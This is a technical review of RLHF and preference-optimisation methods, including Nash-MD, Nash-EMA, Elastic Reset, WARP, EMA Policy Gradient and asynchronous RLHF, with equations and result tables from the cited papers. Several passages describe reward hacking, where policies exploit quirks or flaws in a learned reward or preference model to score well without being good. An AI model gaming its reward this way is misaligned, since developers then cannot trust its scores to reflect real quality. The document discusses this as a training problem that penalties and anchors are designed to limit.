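A buffer of old responses could replace the averaged policy as opponent and use less compute. Drawing at random from the responses that earlier policies wrote for a prompt amounts to sampling from a mixture of those policies, though this only works for prompts that come up repeatedly. Chen and colleagues do this to a small extent in SPIN by also training on one older set of responses. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) reports that SPIN improved when the responses came from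 several past policies.

### The preference game

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, P(y ≻ y′|x), which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. Two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the rate at which its responses win. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium policy chooses each response with probability 1/3.

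An equilibrium also changes less abruptly than the optimum of a reward model. In another of their examples, three groups have conflicting preferences over three responses. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward always gives the first response if one group is 2 percentage points smaller than a third of the population and the other two are equal, but always gives the second if that group is slightly larger than a third. In the first case, the equilibrium policy gives the three responses 34.3, 34.3 and 31.3 per cent of the time, which is close to an equal split.

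As in RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference model:

payoff = P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

(Munos and colleagues write τ for this β and use β for a mixing weight, called w below.) With the penalty there is exactly one equilibrium, and it satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β)

This is the RLHF solution with the reward replaced by the win rate against the equilibrium policy. At β = 0.008, the value used in the paper's experiment, winning one percentage point more often multiplies a response's probability relative to the reference policy by about 3.5.

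### Nash-MD: mixing in the reference

Nash-MD, named after mirror descent, avoids storing old policies. Its opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−w) · π_ref(y)^w

The next policy starts from this mixture and gives more probability to responses that beat it:

π_next(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix))

Here η is the step size, and w = ηβ. Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

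KL(π* ‖ π_next) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π* ‖ π) + 2η²

The first term comes from the pull towards the reference, and the second bounds the overshoot. The proof relies on using the mixture as both starting point and opponent. The mixture wins exactly half the time against itself, and the equilibrium does at least that well against the mixture once the penalties are included, so on balance the update moves towards the equilibrium. With a suitably shrinking η, the distance after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). The latest policy converges, so there is no need to average policies over time.

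One update of the example shows where the improvement comes from. Take equal probabilities as the reference, η = 3 and w = 1/4. The starting policy is 0.154 from the equilibrium in KL divergence. Plain self-play, which has no reference and plays against the current policy, increases the distance to 0.163. Nash-MD reduces it to 0.094. Starting from the mixture but playing against the current policy gives 0.095, so the pull towards the reference does almost all the work and the choice of opponent hardly matters. (The example flatters the pull, because the reference happens to be the equilibrium.)

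The theorem's setting also differs considerably from the experiment's. The theorem covers policies that store a separate probability for every response, and at β = 0.008 it guarantees only that the distance is below 12.5 after 10,000 updates. Its mixing weight is 2/(t + 2) at update t, so the opponent soon becomes almost identical to the current policy. The language-model version keeps w fixed and takes one policy-gradient step at a time. It also mixes the two models' predictions token by token, which is not quite the same as mixing the probabilities of whole responses.

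### Nash-EMA: averaging weights instead of policies

Nash-EMA is closer to fictitious play and uses an EMA model as the opponent. It requires one extra model copy instead of thousands, but the EMA model can behave quite differently from a mixture of the past policies.

Suppose there are two possible responses, and one policy gives the first with probability 0.9 while another gives it with probability 0.001. A mixture that picks either policy at random gives that response 45 per cent of the time. Averaging the policies' weights gives it about 9 per cent of the time if the weights are simply the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Averaging logits multiplies probabilities, so one policy that almost never gives a response can nearly remove it from the average. In a deep network, averaging weights follows this multiplicative rule only approximately.

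Munos and colleagues call the averaged weights a first-order approximation to the mixture. This approximation is accurate when the policies differ so little that their outputs change almost linearly with the weights. But cancelling a cycle requires averaging over the whole cycle, and the policies may differ too much over that span for the approximation to be accurate.

The paper's printed formula for the average interpolates between the current and initial weights instead of updating the average recursively. With a coefficient of 0.999, this would make the opponent almost identical to the starting model. But the averaged model beat the starting model in 97.7 per cent of comparisons, so the experiment must have used a real moving average.

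### The summarisation experiment

All policies started from the same T5X-L model, which had been fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts, and then trained for 10,000 steps. The training signal came from a 3-billion-parameter preference model trained on 92,820 human comparisons. This model agreed with human ratings about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the reward model in the RLHF baseline. Nash-EMA used retention rates of 0.999 and 0.9995, giving half-lives of 693 and 1,386 steps.

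A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the finished policies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each row's policy won, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 points:

| Policy | Against starting model | Against RLHF | Against self-play | Against Nash-MD, w = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0 | – | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| Self-play | 98.3 | 48.9 | – | 40.8 |
| Nash-MD, w = 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 | – |
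| Nash-EMA 0.999, latest policy | 97.0 | 46.8 | 44.5 | 39.1 |
| Nash-EMA 0.999, averaged model | 97.7 | 47.7 | 46.4 | 40.0 |
| Nash-EMA 0.9995, latest policy | 96.1 | 32.0 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Nash-EMA 0.9995, averaged model | 98.0 | 51.0 | 48.8 | 44.7 |
| Frozen starting model as opponent | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 | 16.3 |

Nash-MD with w = 0.125 beat every other model, but it is hard to tell how much of its lead comes from the method. As w rises from 0.125 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, Nash-MD's win rate against RLHF goes from 59.8 to 51.9, 56.1 and 50.1 per cent. A smooth effect of w would not make the win rate fall, rise and fall again, so training runs probably differ by several points by chance alone. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods heavily and present the experiment as an illustration.

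The latest policy did worse the more slowly its opponent was updated. Its win rate against RLHF was 48.9 per cent with self-play, 46.8 and 32.0 per cent with the two moving averages, and 14.8 per cent with a frozen opponent. The policy trained against the frozen model beat that model less often than the self-play policy did, even though it was trained against it. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited quirks of the preference model.

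The averaged models did better. At 0.9995, the average beat the latest policy from the same run in 65.9 per cent of comparisons. The slower average was level with RLHF and with Nash-MD at w = 0.25 and 0.5, so Munos and colleagues go too far in concluding that RLHF and Nash-MD with w up to 0.5 outperform all the Nash-EMA models. However, they did not average the weights of the self-play run, and that average might have been just as good without serving as an opponent.

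The experiment also shows little sign of circular preferences between models, the problem that averaging is meant to solve. All 14 models, including those not in the table, fit a single ranking that no result contradicts by more than the margin of error. Preferences on individual prompts may still be circular. Every method generated new responses throughout, so the experiment did not test sample reuse.

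### From opponent to anchor

Later work has mostly kept the game but dropped the averaged opponent. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) measures the policy's win rate against the current policy, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) does the same for image generators. The second paper warns that jumping straight to the best response can be unstable, so it uses smaller steps.

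Theorists have shown that the latest policy can converge without an averaged opponent. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares how many updates different methods need to come within δ of an equilibrium. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* needs on the order of 1/δ², and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) on the order of 1/δ. The paper itself uses optimistic multiplicative weights, which uses the opponent's last move to predict the next one. This method needs only about log(1/δ) updates after an initial phase, and it reaches the equilibrium of the game that has no KL penalty.

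That proof assumes an equilibrium in which every response has a nonzero probability. This looks unrealistic for language models, which can produce countless nonsensical responses that no unpenalised equilibrium would include. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on games with 10 and 100 responses and lacked the resources to try it on a language model.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that self-play converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. To remove that condition, they add a second penalty for moving away from a recent policy. Their practical method, Nash Prox, uses an averaged copy as the anchor for this second penalty and the current policy as the opponent. WARP, a method for online reinforcement learning, also uses an averaged copy as its anchor.

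In a synthetic game, the best version of Nash Prox updated the average more slowly as training went on. At step t, the new weights made up 1/(0.3t + 1) of the average, so about half the average always came from the last fifth of the run so far. With a fixed half-life, that half would come from a smaller and smaller fraction of the run.

Tiapkin and colleagues also trained a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters. With a larger Gemma model as judge, Nash Prox beat online IPO in 56.3 per cent of comparisons and online DPO in 53.4 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence intervals of ±1.7 points. The comparison with online IPO is more informative because the two methods differ mainly in the extra anchor. They left out Nash-MD because sampling from its geometric mixture was too slow. They estimated about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, which may help explain why the best method in the original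 experiment has not become standard.

Past policies can also serve as a combined reference. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls several earlier policies "opponents", but the current policy writes the responses, and the earlier ones enter the loss only through a weighted sum of their log-probabilities. They therefore act much like the merged reference that helped Fu and Xue's policies withstand noisy labels. On a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, the method scored 52.3 on Arena-Hard, against 48.0 for INPO, which uses only the latest policy and the starting model. It also led by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. These are single scores with no spread over training runs.

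The most thoroughly repeated evidence for an averaged anchor comes from small games. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) trained agents by self-play and compared a penalty for moving away from the averaged weights with a penalty for moving away from uniformly random play. It used 24 seeds per method and calculated exactly how much a perfect opponent could gain. On a version of rock-paper-scissors, the two anchors ended about level. When the game also included a forfeit move that is always worse than playing, the averaged anchor did better, because it stopped pulling the agent towards forfeiting once the agent had learned to avoid it. The averaged model was often harder to exploit than the latest policy, which kept circling near the equilibrium.

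A language model's usual reference already avoids most nonsense, so an averaged anchor has less to gain over it than over random play.

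## EMA Policy Gradient: an averaged anchor in online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, a KL penalty usually keeps the policy close to its frozen starting model. The penalty discourages reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good, but it also limits real improvement. Researchers have tried to ease this trade-off with an averaged copy of the policy, first by periodically resetting the policy to the average, and later by using the average as the anchor for the KL penalty.

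### Elastic Reset

The idea of resets comes from off-policy reinforcement learning, where an agent whose network has been reset can relearn quickly from its replay buffer. RLHF normally trains on fresh responses and has no buffer, so a policy sent back to its starting weights would lose its progress. Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, sends the policy only part of the way back. The algorithm maintains an EMA model during training, and every n steps it does two things:

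1. It copies the EMA model's weights into the policy.
2. It resets the EMA model to the starting model.

The EMA model doesn't process any text during training, so it can sit in ordinary memory instead of on the GPU.

The clearest results come from a translation task that allows an exact measure of drift. One model translates French into English, and another translates that English into German. Training rewards only the German, so the English can degenerate. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, and standard errors over five seeds. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient algorithm, and the last two rows add a KL penalty or Elastic Reset to it.

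| Method | English (drift) | German (the task) |
|---|---|---|
| French-to-English model frozen | 36.3 ± 0.1 | 30.8 ± 0.2 |
| REINFORCE alone | 29.6 ± 0.3 | 33.2 ± 0.3 |
| With KL penalty | 30.8 ± 0.4 | 33.2 ± 0.2 |
| With Elastic Reset | 36.3 ± 0.1 | 32.9 ± 0.1 |

Elastic Reset matched the frozen model's English quality and lost only 0.3 points in German. Its scores also varied less between seeds, which is some evidence of more consistent training, though five seeds give an imprecise estimate of the spread.

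Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer technical questions. Elastic Reset raised the reward by 0.96, compared with 0.81 for PPO, the most common RLHF algorithm at the time. Before this training, the model solved 11.0 per cent of HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt. It solved 7.8 per cent after PPO and still solved 11.0 per cent after Elastic Reset, a difference of about five of the benchmark's 164 problems. The paper reports the spread of the reward over three reward models, but not over repeated training runs.

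The published settings are hard to reconcile with the mechanism. The translation runs used a retention rate of 0.99, with 23,000 steps between resets. If the EMA model is updated after every step, as the paper describes, the starting model's share of it halves every 69 steps, and almost none of that share remains by the next reset. Resetting the EMA model should then make no difference, but it did in an ablation on film reviews, with a half-life of 138 steps and about 22,000 steps between resets. The EMA model was probably updated less often than the paper implies.

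### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, made the EMA model the anchor of the KL penalty. Their method combines weights at three stages:

1. **Anchor.** During each reinforcement learning run, the penalty measures divergence from the EMA model, which has a retention rate of 0.99 and a half-life of 69 steps.
2. **Merging.** WARP combines two runs that received the prompts in different orders. The runs change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so a plain average would shorten the change to 71 per cent of its length. WARP uses spherical interpolation, which preserves the length.
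3. **Interpolation.** WARP moves the merged model back towards the model from which the runs started, keeping 30 per cent of the change. The result is the starting model for the next iteration.

The experiments used the 7B version of Google's Gemma. With a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. Without a penalty it rose very quickly, but the KL divergence from the starting model reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, and Ramé and colleagues attribute most of the rise to reward hacking. An averaged anchor with β = 0.1 allowed the reward to keep rising. At small divergences, the fixed anchor with β = 0.01 did equally well. (For this comparison the text gives a retention rate of 0.9, which would make the half-life about 7 steps.)

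The same reward model provided both the training signal and these scores. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects human preferences accurately only near the starting model, so they also compared the policies' answers with those of other models. A positive score in the table means the policy in that row did better in the comparison, and a score of 1.5 would mean its answers were always much better.

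| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (Google's release) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Averaged anchor only | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, 1 iteration | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, 3 iterations | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, 5 iterations | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The averaged anchor alone only matched Google's existing release, and WARP's lead came from the other two stages and from repeating the process. Three iterations take 46,000 training steps across the six runs, about five times as many as a single run, so extra training may explain part of the gain.

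### The lag between policy and average

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, apply the averaged anchor to reasoning and search tasks. They compare it to the target network in deep Q-learning, but the anchor replaces a fixed reference instead of a moving target, so its stability needs a separate argument, which they provide.

Write θ for the policy's weights, θ_avg for the average and δ = θ − θ_avg for the lag between them. For a small lag, the KL divergence is approximately ½ · δᵀFδ. Here F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to small changes of the weights in each direction. The gradient of the penalty is then Fδ, so the penalty acts like a spring that pulls harder as the lag grows. With learning rate α, reward gradient g and retention rate ρ, one step of training is

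θ ← θ + αg − αβFδ

θ_avg ← ρ · θ_avg + (1 − ρ) · θ

where the second line uses the policy's weights from before the step. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the new lag. Along one eigenvector of F, with eigenvalue λ (the policy's sensitivity in that direction), it is

δ_new = (ρ − αβλ) · δ + αg

Each step multiplies the old lag by ρ − αβλ and adds a new push from the reward. If the gradient and the Fisher matrix stay roughly constant, the lag settles whenever this factor lies between −1 and 1. The factor is always below 1, so only the lower bound matters, and it gives the stability condition

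αβλ_max < 1 + ρ

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. If αβλ_max lies between ρ and 1 + ρ, the lag still settles, but in the most sensitive direction it overshoots and changes sign at every step. Above 1 + ρ, the oscillations grow without limit.

A fixed anchor has ρ = 1 and a limit of 2. At a retention rate of 0.99 the limit is 1.99, so a slow average is almost as stable as a fixed anchor by this measure. An anchor that copies the policy at every step has ρ = 0 and a limit of 1. These limits assume plain gradient steps, but Zhang and Ba trained with a version of Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Inserting the listed learning rate is therefore not enough to check the condition.

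### A limit on speed instead of distance

A stable lag doesn't mean that the policy stays near its starting point. When the lag has settled, its size is

δ = αg / ((1 − ρ) + αβλ)

Suppose the reward pushes the policy one unit per step along a single direction, with ρ = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01. The lag then settles at 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 units, where the penalty cancels 0.01 · 50 = 0.5 units of each step. The policy therefore keeps moving at half a unit per step, and the average follows at the same speed.

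With a fixed anchor, the pull grows with the distance from the starting model. At 100 units, the pull equals the push and the policy stops moving.

| Steps | Distance without a penalty | With a fixed anchor | With an averaged anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 39 | 41 |
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 72 |
| 200 | 200 | 87 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 525 |

The two anchors have nearly the same effect at first, because the average has hardly moved. After that, the fixed anchor limits how far the policy can move, while the averaged anchor limits only how fast. If β were ten times larger, the policy would stop at 10 units under the fixed anchor. Under the averaged anchor, it would slow to 9 per cent of full speed but could still reach any distance given enough time.

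A reward's push usually isn't constant. Suppose it shrinks steadily from 2 units per step at the start to zero at the reward's maximum, 200 units away. The fixed anchor stops the policy halfway, at 100, where the push and the anchor's pull are both 1. With the averaged anchor, the policy reaches the maximum, because the average catches up as the policy slows down and the pull disappears. This helps if the policy at the maximum really is better, but if the maximum is a flaw in the reward model, the averaged anchor only delays reaching it.

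Developers who use an averaged anchor with an imperfect reward therefore need a separate limit on the distance from the starting model, as they do with TR-DPO. WARP's interpolation stage is a partial safeguard because it undoes 70 per cent of the merged change in every iteration.

### Penalising tokens or whole responses

Zhang and Ba build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. GRPO then makes the tokens of above-average responses more probable and those of below-average responses less probable. It uses clipping to limit large changes and applies a KL penalty to each token.

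WARP instead applies its penalty to the whole response. To see the difference, let dₙ be the log-ratio for token n, log(π/π_anchor), given the text before it. The coefficient of that token in the gradient of the penalty is

sequence-level: dₙ + dₙ₊₁ + … + d_L

token-level: dₙ

where L is the last token. The sequence-level version gives the correct gradient for the KL divergence between whole responses. It accounts for the fact that an early token can lead to text on which the policy and the anchor disagree, which the token-level version ignores.

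The sequence-level coefficient is also much noisier. If the log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first token's coefficient in a 10,000-token response has a standard deviation of 10, a hundred times that of the token-level version. Zhang and Ba conclude that the token-level penalty suits reasoning models better, because these models produce long responses and receive reliable rewards.

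GRPO estimates the token-level penalty from only the token the policy sampled. The paper's second contribution, the Top-k KL estimator, calculates the penalty exactly for the k most probable tokens and samples one more token to represent the rest of the vocabulary. Zhang and Ba set k to 32, while modern vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. The estimator needs little memory and is less noisy than GRPO's.

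KL divergence can be measured in two directions. Reverse KL, the usual choice in RLHF, mainly penalises the policy for choosing tokens that are unlikely under the anchor. Forward KL swaps the two models and penalises the policy for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the anchor, which tends to keep its responses more varied.

### Results on search and mathematics

In the search experiments, a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters learned to use a search engine while answering questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over seven test sets and for two of them separately:

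| Method | Average | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| WARP | 10.6 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 31.2 | 29.7 | 12.8 |
| GRPO with averaged anchor | 34.8 | 34.5 | 19.4 |
| Averaged anchor and Top-k reverse KL | 36.4 | 36.0 | 20.2 |
| The same with an entropy term | 42.5 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Averaged anchor and Top-k forward KL | 42.3 | 45.8 | 34.7 |

The average score rises by 11.1 points from GRPO to the version with forward KL. The averaged anchor accounts for 3.6 of these points and the change of estimator for 7.5. The anchor raised the score on all seven test sets, by between 0.3 and 6.6 points. That is encouraging, but the seven scores come from the same trained model, so we can't tell from them how much a second training run would differ. The largest gain is on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions but counts as much in the average as the larger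 sets.

The estimator's share of the gain is harder to interpret. The forward KL run used half the learning rate of the others, so its lead over GRPO's estimator may partly reflect that change. Reverse KL at the normal learning rate gained only 1.6 points until Zhang and Ba added a term that shifts probability from the 32 most probable tokens to the rest. Both high-scoring versions discourage the policy from settling on a few tokens too early. More exploration may therefore explain much of the jump to 42 per cent, which came after the averaged anchor was in place.

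(The abstract on the ICML 2026 page for Zhang and Ba gives an average relative improvement of 33.3 per cent over GRPO, compared with 35.6 per cent in the full paper. The lower figure implies an average score of 41.6 per cent, which is also the full paper's score for a noisier version of the estimator.)

Zhang and Ba cite WARP's low score as evidence against the sequence-level penalty. However, WARP and GRPO differ in more than the form of the penalty, and WARP scored so close to the untrained model that its training seems to have hardly worked. If the comparison included WARP's interpolation stage, that stage alone would have removed most of what the policy learned. A more convincing test would use GRPO with the same averaged anchor and change only the penalty.

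On mathematics, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 43.0 per cent over six test sets before training, 50.3 after GRPO and 52.8 after EMA Policy Gradient. The gains over GRPO range from 1.3 points on MATH500 and Minerva to 4.6 on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so 4.6 points is between one and two problems. The results also improved when the model had 16 attempts at each problem, so the policy didn't just become more reliable on problems it could already solve. The paper attributes these gains to the anchor in its discussion but to the anchor and the estimator together in its abstract, so the anchor's share is uncertain.

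The best setting on the search tasks was a retention rate of 0.99 with an update every ten steps, which gives a half-life of about 690 steps. This setting also beat a fixed anchor when both used the Top-k estimator, so the anchor's benefit doesn't depend on GRPO's noisier estimate. The half-life is ten times as long as WARP's, while that of TR-DPO's soft reference is less than one step. In the one-dimensional example, such a slow average would keep the policy within about 6 per cent of its path under a fixed anchor for the first 200 steps, so its benefit should appear mainly in longer runs.

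Zhang and Ba point out that the averaged anchor needs no extra set of weights, because GRPO already stores a reference model. This holds only if those weights are stored at high enough precision. At the paper's learning rate of 0.000001, BF16 rounding would keep a typical weight in the average from changing for thousands of steps, so the anchor would in practice be fixed.

### From checkable answers to learned preferences

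The search and mathematics questions have known answers, so a program can check whether a response is correct. A correct answer remains correct however far the policy has moved from its starting model, so limiting that distance offers little protection against a flawed reward and mostly slows learning. These tasks therefore favour an averaged anchor.

A learned reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the starting model. Zhang and Ba's results are therefore good evidence that an averaged anchor can help a policy optimize a reliable reward, but weak evidence that it is safe with a learned one. WARP's experiments are closer to preference learning, and in their side-by-side comparisons, a policy trained with the averaged anchor alone did no better than Google's release.

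Combining two penalties can limit both how fast and how far the policy moves. In the example with a constant push of one unit, adding a weaker penalty towards the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.002, would stop the policy 500 units from its start, where the penalty's pull equals the push. The averaged anchor would then affect only how quickly the policy gets there. Nash Prox combines a penalty towards a fixed reference with one towards an averaged copy, and the same combination would be worth testing in RLHF with a reward model.

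## Asynchronous RLHF: how stale the training samples may be

Online reinforcement learning usually alternates between generating responses with the policy and training the policy on them. Doing both at once saves time, but the policy always trains on responses from an earlier version of itself. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how old those responses can be before quality suffers.

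Generation produces one token at a time, while training processes whole responses in parallel, so each has its own specialised software. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the generation library vLLM produces 128-token responses 12 times as fast as Hugging Face's Transformers, the most popular training library. Running both kinds of software on the same GPUs takes extra memory and switching time. Giving each its own GPUs leaves one group idle while the other works, unless both run at the same time. In asynchronous RLHF, some GPUs generate batch t with the current weights while the others train the policy on batch t − 1, so each sample is one update old when training uses it.

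### A test that changes only the age of the samples

The main experiments use Pythia models that summarise Reddit posts. A "gold" reward model with 6.7 billion parameters stands in for human annotators. It relabels the preference dataset and measures how often the trained policies' summaries beat human-written ones. The policies train on scores from a smaller reward model fitted to the relabelled pairs. If a policy merely exploits flaws in the smaller model, its gold win rate should level off or fall, so the design can detect overoptimisation.

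Each run makes 256 updates of 512 samples, about 131,000 samples in all. The policy generates enough samples for N updates, trains on them in N batches, then generates again. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls the same schedule semi-online DPO and uses s instead of N.

| N | Rounds of generation | Average staleness | Highest staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0 | 0 |
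| 4 | 64 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 16 | 16 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 64 | 4 | 31.5 | 63 |

Every run trains on the same number of samples, uses each one once, and keeps the starting model as its reference. This makes the comparison a cleaner test of staleness than the BPO experiments, where the reference changed along with the age of the samples.

### Four ways to learn from the same scores

PPO corrects for staleness with the importance ratio π/π_old, a token's current probability divided by its probability when it was generated. Large ratios make training unstable, so PPO also clips them. Once the ratio moves outside a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the reward favours, the sample stops contributing to the gradient.

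PPO's win rate was highest at N = 1, nearly as high at N = 2, and lower as N grew further. But the results for all values of N lay on the same curve of win rate against KL divergence from the starting model. Stale samples apparently slowed PPO's progress along this curve without lowering the win rate at a given KL divergence. Clipping would have this effect, since it removes more samples from the gradient as the policy changes. Longer training might then recover the lost win rate, but it would take up the time that asynchronous training is supposed to save.

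Noukhovitch and colleagues compared PPO with three alternatives:

- **RLOO** (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) generates several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. The version in the experiment also uses importance ratios and clipping.
- **Online DPO** generates two responses, lets the reward model pick the better one, and applies the DPO loss to the pair.
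- **Best-of-2 fine-tuning** also generates two responses, but only trains the policy to imitate the better one.

PPO did best on fresh samples. As N increased, PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance, while online DPO kept most of its own. At N = 64, only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount. Best-of-2 fine-tuning also did poorly on stale samples. That comparison is less direct, because best-of-2 overfitted quickly and so was run at a third of the learning rate.

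### Why DPO tolerates old samples

Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that online DPO is robust because its loss is contrastive, meaning that it raises one response and lowers another. The best-of-2 result supports this, since that method saw the same kind of pairs and ignored the worse response. RLOO makes the explanation less convincing. With two responses per prompt and no importance ratio, its gradient for a pair is

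½ · (r₁ − r₂) · [∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. The bracket is the same as in DPO's gradient, so both methods push a given pair in the same direction. Yet when Noukhovitch and colleagues tested a version of RLOO with this gradient, its performance fell to zero at N = 16. (The main text says that RLOO generates one response per prompt, but the method needs at least two, and the appendix sets the number to two.)

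RLOO and DPO differ in how they weight the pair. RLOO uses the reward gap, which stays the same however far the policy has already separated the two responses, while DPO uses σ(−β·m), which falls as the margin m grows.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* why lowering the probability of bad responses is riskier with stale data. A method that lowers their log-probability can always improve its objective by lowering it further, because the logarithm has no lower limit. This causes little trouble with fresh samples, since a response that has become improbable is rarely sampled again. A stored response stays in the data however improbable it becomes, so training keeps lowering its probability and eventually damages the model.

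TOPR gives each good response a constant weight of 1 and each bad response a weight of min(π/μ, 1), where π is the response's probability under the model being trained and μ is its probability under the model that generated it. A bad response whose probability has fallen to a tenth of μ has a weight of 0.1. TOPR trains on single responses rather than pairs.

The table shows how much weight each method leaves on a bad response, relative to the weight the response had when it was generated. It assumes that DPO's margin starts at zero with β = 0.1 and that the probability of the chosen response doesn't change.

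| Probability of the bad response | REINFORCE or RLOO, uncorrected | PPO, clipped at 0.8 | DPO | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at generation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half as high | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| A thousandth | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻¹³ times as high | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 10⁻¹³ |

Uncorrected REINFORCE never stops updating the policy on a given sample, PPO stops almost immediately, and DPO stops late. If performance depends on the weight each method gives a sample, we would expect DPO to outperform the other two on stale data but still leave room for improvement.

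Le Roux and colleagues compared REINFORCE, PPO, DPO and TOPR on GSM8K. Llama 3 8B generated 16 solutions for each of 7,473 training problems, and each method made one pass over these solutions without a KL penalty. REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its answers were unusable. PPO made little progress. DPO did better than either, but TOPR clearly outperformed DPO.

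So a method can tolerate stale samples without comparing pairs of responses, provided its push against bad responses fades. TOPR also keeps pushing correct solutions up at full weight, whereas DPO can let them become less likely. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because when all 16 solutions to a problem are correct or all are incorrect, DPO has no pairs to train on, while TOPR can use all 16.

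Importance sampling without TOPR's upper limit of 1 did just as well under the normal settings. It failed only when Le Roux and colleagues made the conditions harder, with 60 per cent incorrect solutions and almost no limit on the size of the gradient. The model then gave bad reasoning 31 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training. In ordinary use, therefore, most of the benefit probably comes from having the ratio at all, and the limit is a safeguard. Either way, the system has to store each response's probability under the model that wrote it. DPO needs no such record. (Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony uses yet another loss for samples from other policies.)

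### Larger policies and larger reward models

Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the online DPO runs with policies of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, keeping the reward model at 410 million. With the smallest policy, the runs at N = 16 and N = 32 ended far from the best combination of win rate and KL, but with the largest, even the run at N = 64 ended close to it. Larger policies therefore seem to tolerate older samples, though all the policies tested were much smaller than current models.

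A bigger reward model let the policy reach a given win rate at a lower KL divergence, which means less overoptimisation, but stale samples lowered the win rate as much as they did with a smaller reward model. At N = 64, the smallest reward model produced the highest win rate.

These results suggest that SAPO's estimated delay of 18 steps, which corresponds to N = 37 here, is harmless, and SAPO's policies were larger than any tested here. But the results give no reason to expect the delay to help. Noukhovitch and colleagues cite 2024 work by Daniele Calandriello and colleagues, in which learning from an averaged model's responses was no better than learning from the current policy's, and sometimes worse.

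### What one step of staleness buys

If generation takes g seconds per step and training takes h, running them one after the other takes g + h seconds. Running them at the same time takes at least the longer of the two, so the time per step can fall by at most half, and only when g = h.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained as a general chatbot on eight GPUs, and with Rho 1B, a small model trained on school mathematics problems. GPT-4o compared the chatbot's answers with human-written ones. The mathematics score is the percentage of GSM8K problems answered correctly.

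| Model and method | Score, synchronous | Score, asynchronous | Minutes, synchronous | Minutes, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, online DPO | 57.2 | 57.2 | 213 | 154 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PPO | 53.0 | 52.6 | 507 | 446 |
| Rho 1B, online DPO | 52.2 | 52.6 | 218 | 129 |

Quality was nearly the same in every row. PPO lost only 0.4 points, so the choice of loss seems to matter little when samples are one update old. Online DPO's robustness helps only with longer delays.

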